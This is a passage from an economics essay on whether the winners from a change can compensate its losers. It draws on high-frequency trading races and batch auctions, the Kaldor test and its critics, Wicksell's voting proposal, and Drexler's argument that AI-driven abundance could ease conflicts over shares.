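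Inventors seem to keep very little of the gain from innovation. In 2004, William Nordhaus examined how prices and profits in American business responded to rising productivity between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that innovators first capture about 7% of the benefit and that competitors erode this by about a fifth each year, so over time innovators keep 2.2%. The largest technology companies have grown since 2001, so the share may have risen. If he is even roughly right, customers receive nearly all the gain. It is encouraging that the gains spread so widely, but this doesn't help the drug company that lost its sales to a better product.

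### A race measured in microseconds

None of these totals measures self-defeating rivalry separately, though it is the first kind of harm an optimist would hope to remove. Economists have observed one rivalry, in share trading, almost in full.

Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share for £100.01, and news from Chicago then makes it worth £100.05. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while other traders try to buy before he can. The exchange's computer processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so whoever is first by a millionth of a second wins. If a buyer wins, the dealer loses 4p on each share. Dealers protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors pay for that gap. To be first, traders spend heavily on microwave links, undersea cables and space beside the exchange's machines.

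Ordinary market records list only the orders that changed something, so they don't show the losers of a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the exchange's replies to traders who were too late. Britain's financial regulator, where two of the three worked, had used its legal powers to obtain them. The data contain 2.2 billion messages about 350 companies' shares over 43 trading days in 2015.

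They counted a race when at least two traders tried to take the same offer, or when one tried to take it and another tried to cancel it. At least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second trader could not have been reacting to the first. The longest gap allowed varied with how busy the exchange's computer was, up to half a thousandth of a second.

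Traders raced to trade a typical large company's shares 537 times a day, about once a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. About 4% of the time, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's system. All the races in one company's shares took up less than a twentieth of a second a day, but they accounted for 22% of trading.

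The average race was worth about £2. Together, the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain, or 42p for every £10,000 of shares traded. Extending this to the world's stock exchanges gives about $5 billion a year. Aquilina and colleagues put the plausible range at $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mostly on how close in time two messages must be to count as a race. The world figure assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. Since $5 billion is about 0.006% of the world's output, society would have to end a great many such rivalries to achieve savings on the scale of Olson's.

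### Taking turns ten times a second

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed a remedy before anyone had measured the races on this scale. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then hold an auction with a single price for all trades. When news arrived, the dealer would usually have time to cancel. If he didn't, several traders would bid for his share at once, and their competition would push the price towards £100.05, so he would get most of what the share is worth.

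If auctions were held a tenth of a second apart, speed would hardly matter. A trader who is 10 millionths of a second faster than a rival would gain only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction closed, which is 0.01% of the time.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, assuming dealers pass on all they save. One of them, Eric Budish, had helped devise the remedy, so the estimate is not independent. But the failed messages record the races directly, and the estimate of the races' value depends much less on theory than Harberger's figure for monopoly does.

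The present arrangement benefits the fastest traders. Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the trading against outdated offers but had posted only 42% of those offers, which means much of their profit came from slower traders.

The current system also benefits the exchanges. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) estimate in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that American exchanges earned $675 million to $790 million in 2015 from selling fast data and space next to their computers, and perhaps $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion by 2022. Their fees for trading itself averaged a hundredth of a cent per share. In the economists' model, one exchange that switched to auctions would win customers from the rest. But the others could copy it, and then competition would keep trading fees low while the income from selling speed disappeared, leaving every exchange worse off than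 it is now.

The exchanges are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and they cooperate by keeping the flawed design. As with the landlords, this cooperation harms outsiders. Budish and colleagues suggest that a regulator could end it without ordering any exchange to change, by giving the first exchange to switch a short period without imitators or by reducing its costs. The fast traders and the other exchanges would still lose.

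### Could the winners pay?

Suppose two trading firms win £10 million a year from investors. Each spends £3 million on speed, of which £2 million pays for equipment and engineers and £1 million is pure profit for the exchange. These figures are invented:

| Millions of pounds a year | Continuous trading | Auctions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Two trading firms | 4 | 0 | −4 |
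| Exchange | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Total** | **−4** | **0** | **+4** |

The net gain of £4 million is the equipment and labour that the race no longer uses up. The firms could save even more by agreeing to stop racing, but investors would still lose £10 million. With auctions, investors could pay the firms and the exchange £6 million and still be £4 million ahead, so the change is a potential Pareto improvement.

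Nicholas Kaldor, who proposed this test in 1939, thought it let economists recommend policies without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, since the winners could always secure everyone's consent. Calabresi objects that being able to compensate the losers is not the same as compensating them. If bargaining cost nothing, the winners would pay, and the change would be an ordinary gain without losers. In the real world they often can't pay, and then calling the change an improvement means deciding that the investors' £10 million matters more than the other side's £6 million. Most people would decide that it does, but they would be making a judgement about who deserves what.

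Richard Posner, a judge and leading defender of the economic approach to law, suggested treating winners and losers as alike because we know nothing about them. Calabresi replies that this works only while we call them A and B. Once we look at a real case, we learn that A is a pension fund and B is one of six trading firms.

The test can also approve both a change and its reversal, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed. Suppose Ann has two bottles of wine and Ben has one loaf, and both prefer a bottle and a loaf to two of either. A change would leave Ann with one bottle and Ben with two loaves. Ben could win Ann's consent by giving her most of his second loaf and still gain, so the change passes the test. Now suppose the change has happened, but Ben gave Ann nothing. If they went back, Ann would regain her second bottle and Ben would lose a loaf. She could win his consent by giving him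 most of that bottle, so the reversal passes too. If Ben had actually compensated Ann, the contradiction would not arise, because she would not want to go back.

Losers can be paid only if they can be identified. The six trading firms would be easy to identify, but it would be harder to find the engineers who build microwave towers or a firm that has just borrowed money to join the race. In 1997, nobody could have known that Kerala's boat builders would be among those to compensate.

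The payer also has to learn how much each loser loses. A trading firm knows its own profits and has a strong incentive to exaggerate them. Aquilina and colleagues had a regulator's legal powers and took about three years from first receiving the data to finish a draft, yet their estimates for Britain still range from about £30 million to £100 million a year. If firms knew they would be compensated, they might also build faster links in order to be paid for giving them up, which would make the race worse.

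The losers also have to believe that they will be paid. Stiglitz saw this in Washington when the users of cheap public electricity refused a plan that protected them, because no administration could bind the next one. Paying the losers in full at the start removes their risk, but the next government may disregard the payment and restore the old privilege, leaving the people who paid with nothing in return.

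Governments do sometimes manage to compensate the losers. In 2016 and 2017, the United States held an auction to move airwaves from television to mobile phones. The regulator offered television stations a high price for their channels and lowered it round by round, and a station could drop out whenever the offer became too low. The owner of a single station gained nothing by pretending to need more, because dropping out early would only mean losing a worthwhile sale. Stations sold for about $10 billion in total, and the buyers of the airwaves paid nearly $20 billion. The sellers agreed to the price and received cash, but viewers who had watched the closed stations with an aerial were not compensated.

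Losers from trade policy have been compensated less well. In 2013, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson reported that in the American areas facing the most new competition from Chinese imports, government payments of every kind had risen by only about a tenth as much as earnings had fallen. American consumers and exporters may well have gained enough to offset the rest of the loss, but hardly any of that gain reached the people who had lost their jobs.

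### Voting on the bill together with the spending

Compensation is easier to trust if it is part of the change. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed something close to this in 1896. Parliaments voted on spending and taxes separately, which let a majority buy what it wanted with other people's money. Wicksell wanted parliaments to consider each item of spending together with a tax to pay for it and several ways of dividing that tax among taxpayers.

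Suppose a bridge costs 90 and is worth 60 to one villager, 40 to a second and 5 to a third. If each pays 30, the third votes against it. If they instead pay 52, 35 and 3, they gain 8, 5 and 2, and all vote for it. Whenever a project is worth more than it costs, some division like this exists. Wicksell also argued that if no division of the cost could win general consent, this proved the project was not worth having.

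That proof is weaker than he thought, because only the villagers know what the bridge is worth to them. If the first villager says 30 instead of 60, hoping for a smaller bill, the stated values add up to 75 and the village rejects a bridge that everyone could have gained from. The point system for hospitals that exchange kidneys has an advantage here because it charges points for transplants that the exchange can count.

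Wicksell stopped short of requiring full unanimity because one stubborn person could then block a project or hold out for most of the gain. He therefore wanted approval from a very large majority, such as five sixths. He also thought that the procedure presupposed a just distribution of property, since people with unjust privileges could otherwise use their votes to keep them.

Under a five-sixths rule, the majority could outvote the fanatic who objects to any help for heretics, and the 13% of men in Riyadh who opposed letting women work. It could also outvote a small group with a good complaint. The fast traders are far fewer than a sixth of the people with money in shares, so investors could vote for auctions and keep the whole £10 million without compensating them. Near-unanimity gives the majority a reason to compensate large groups of losers, but not small ones. Across eight billion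 people, a five-sixths rule would allow a change that harmed 1.3 billion.

### If there were a thousand times as much

Paying losers is cheaper when there is more to pay them with. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that advanced AI could expand the world's resources so much that rivals would have little reason to fight over them. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, compares two amounts of growth. Two parties begin with half a unit each:

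| | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Party with 10% of the new total | 0.15 | 100 |
| Party with half of it | 0.75 | 500 |
| Party with 90% of it | 1.35 | 900 |

If two parties start with 0.5 each and the total grows by half, a party left with 10% of the new total falls to 0.15 and has good reason to resist. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, that party's 10% is worth 100, and both parties end up far better off despite the very unequal division.

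The stronger party also has less reason to be greedy when the total gain is large. Drexler measures the value of resources by their logarithm. Suppose a party that holds half of today's total can either accept half of the new total or try to take 90% of it, and a failed attempt leaves it with what it has now. If the total grows by half, the attempt is worth making as long as its chance of failing is below 59%. If the total grows a thousandfold, that chance must be below 8%. A war could leave the party with much less than it has now, which would lower both thresholds.

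This argument holds only if both sides foresee the growth and make a single decision. If growth comes a few percent at a time, each year's decision looks like the middle column of the table, and the parties may fight over every step. Drexler states this condition explicitly in a later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He also accepts that abundance doesn't satisfy a wish for power over others, and that rapid change may disrupt people's lives in ways his diagrams leave out. He claims only that "(almost) everyone" would be better off.

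Concern about relative income weakens the result too. The party with 10% has 200 times as much as before, but the average is 1,000 times as high. Under the formula used for neighbours' incomes, that party is worse off if a is above about 0.77. Most of the evidence suggests a lower value, though some people probably care that much.

The more serious difficulty is that Drexler's example starts the weaker party with 10%. Someone who lives by her labour may have nothing to sell once machines do the same work for less, and growth alone does not give her a share of what the machines produce. The machines' owners could make her better off at very little cost to themselves, but she would have to rely on them, or on a government, to keep paying long after they had stopped needing anything from her.
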